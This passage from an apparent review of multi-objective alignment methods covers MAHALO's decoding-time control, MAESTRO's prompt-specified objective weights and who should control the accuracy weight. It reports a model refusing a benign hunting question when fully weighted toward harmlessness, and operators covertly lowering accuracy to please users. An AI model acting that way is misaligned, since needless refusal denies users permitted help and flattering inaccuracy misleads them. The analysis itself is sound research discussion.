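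One of their examples shows how a working control could change an answer. When the question was what Real Madrid's president thought about Cristiano Ronaldo's contract, the helpfulness head's answer added speculation about the player's future, while the honesty head's answer kept to the supplied text.

MAHALO has a second control, which acts while the model writes. At each step the model drafts five continuations, and a scoring model for one objective picks the best. This control had much larger effects than the first, and showed that the objectives conflict once a control is strong enough to move them. In mathematics, accuracy rose from 68.5% to 79.9% while engagement fell from 51% to 46%. In the tutorials, choosing for accuracy raised it from 64% to 71% and lowered engagement from 34% to 27%.

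On general questions, choosing by truthfulness raised the trained model's truthfulness score from 0.248 to 0.363. But choosing by helpfulness raised it to 0.389, and choosing by honesty to 0.411, so the truthfulness scorer is not a reliable way to select for truth. This may be partly because the scorers were trained on complete answers but had to judge fragments here. The large gain in mathematics came from a scorer trained on problems with known solutions, and Shen and colleagues conclude that this kind of search works best when a program can check the result. A claim-by-claim fact-checker might therefore work better than a general truthfulness score, but they did not try one.

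### Weights in the prompt

A third approach trains one model to take the desired weights from its prompt. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, put an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" and a short description of each objective before the user's question. During training, their method, MAESTRO, draws new weights $\mathbf{w}$ for every prompt, writes them into the instruction and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the rewards. PPO then trains the model to follow the instruction.

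The title's question arises because a model learns best from the weightings that appear most often in training. The researchers draw weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of weights that add up to 1. Its parameters $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ determine whether most draws are balanced or extreme. Of three fixed settings of $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$, the one that produced mostly balanced draws worked best for harmlessness against helpfulness and worst for humor against helpfulness.

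MAESTRO therefore changes the distribution during training, as if an adversary were choosing the weightings that the current policy serves worst:

$$\max_\theta \min_{\boldsymbol{\alpha}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim\text{Dir}(\boldsymbol{\alpha})}\big[J_{\mathbf{w}}(\pi_\theta)\big].$$

$J_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the average weighted reward when the model receives weights $\mathbf{w}$. The adversary compares answers by a smoothed rank within each batch so that the reward with the largest scale does not dominate this choice. These ranks average one half for every objective, so an objective does not get extra training just because all its scores are low.

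The policy still learns from the raw rewards, so instructing the model to weight two objectives at 50% each doesn't guarantee them equal influence, for the reason Ichihara and colleagues worked out for GRPO.

The value heads used in training are the closest counterpart to Horde in any of these systems, although Lee and colleagues don't draw the comparison. The model has one head per objective, which predicts that objective's reward under the current policy. The training algorithm uses the weights from the prompt to combine the resulting advantages. The heads' estimates can be added safely, like those of prediction demons that share a policy.

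The experiments used Llama-2-7B. The table's GPU hours are for training on harmlessness and helpfulness, and its other columns give each method's weighted reward at its worst weighting. Rewarded Soups and Bone Soups train one model per objective and average the models' parameters. Rewards-in-Context and Panacea, like MAESTRO, train one adjustable model.

| Method | GPU hours | Worst case, harmless and helpful | Worst case, summary and faithful |
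|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 0.293 | −0.274 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 0.407 | −0.184 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 0.024 | −0.244 |
| Panacea | 20.4 | 0.315 | −0.618 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 0.760 | −0.282 |

Training a separate PPO model for each of the eleven weightings tested took 101.9 GPU hours, or about 9.3 per model. MAESTRO covered all eleven in roughly the GPU time needed to train one. Its lead on harmlessness and helpfulness also held when the researchers scored the same answers with reward models not used in training.

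The MAESTRO experiments did not include factual accuracy as an objective. The closest objective was faithfulness in summaries of Reddit posts, meaning that a summary adds nothing the post doesn't state. MAESTRO had no clear advantage there. Its worst-case result was worse than those of three of the other four methods. On a measure of the whole front, it scored 1.478 and Bone Soups 1.470, a gap far smaller than the variation between runs. The two reward models scored summaries almost independently, so the methods had little conflict to manage. In the other experiments, the prompt described helpfulness as a "fact-rich response with details", but the reward did not check whether the facts were right.

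How well a model follows weights given in its prompt may also depend on the model and how it is trained. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO, an earlier method that uses DPO to train a model on such prompts, and found that the model's answers hardly changed with the weights. The original work used a larger model, trained all of its parameters and trained for longer.

A control with a strong effect causes problems at its extreme settings. When MAESTRO's model was asked which animals one can hunt for fun, it listed several when fully weighted toward helpfulness, also gave advice about licenses and local laws at equal weights, and refused to answer when fully weighted toward harmlessness. A model fully weighted toward accuracy would probably behave similarly and abstain on most questions.

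### Who should be able to lower the weight on accuracy

All three language-model papers favor adjustable weights because people want different things. Zhou and colleagues warn that training on average preferences can sideline groups whose views the data underrepresents. Shen and colleagues expect adjustable models to respect a wider range of values and give users and operators clearer control over trade-offs, but add that "poorly chosen objective settings" can cause undesirable behavior. None of the papers discusses whether accuracy should be adjustable in the same way as humor.

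The argument from diverse values is weaker for accuracy, because readers can reasonably disagree about how playful an answer should be but not about whether a volcano erupted in 1912. Some apparent demand for less accuracy is really demand for a different task, such as writing a story about a dragon, where fact-checking isn't useful. FLAME left such requests out of its factuality pairs. The developers of a storytelling app still have no reason to want a wrong answer when a child asks how far away the moon is.

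Users legitimately differ in how much they mind a wrong guess. In TruthRL's experiments, penalizing abstention instead of rewarding it produced some extra correct answers and even more extra wrong ones. A quiz player might gladly accept that exchange, but someone checking a drug dose should not. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence in the question, which would let each of them choose. The quiz player gets more correct answers in return for the extra errors, whereas giving accuracy less weight relative to preference may only make answers more appealing.

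It also matters who changes the weight, because a user who asks for guesses knows that the answers are guesses. An operator can lower the weight on accuracy without telling anyone, and may profit from doing so if agreeable answers keep people on the service. Users would have trouble noticing the loss of accuracy, since the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study rated the most error-prone answers the most accurate. There is a good case for letting operators raise the weight freely but lower it only to a fixed minimum, and for requiring them to disclose the setting.

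The three designs differ in how easily a developer could enforce such a minimum. With MODPO, the developer can choose not to release models trained below it. With MAH-DPO, the weights are numbers in the software that runs the model, so a hosting company can restrict their range, although anyone with a copy of the model can change them. A prompt-conditioned model is the hardest to restrict because its weights are written as ordinary text in the prompt. An operator can fix the official instruction, but a user might type a second one with different percentages, and Lee and colleagues did not test which one their model would follow.
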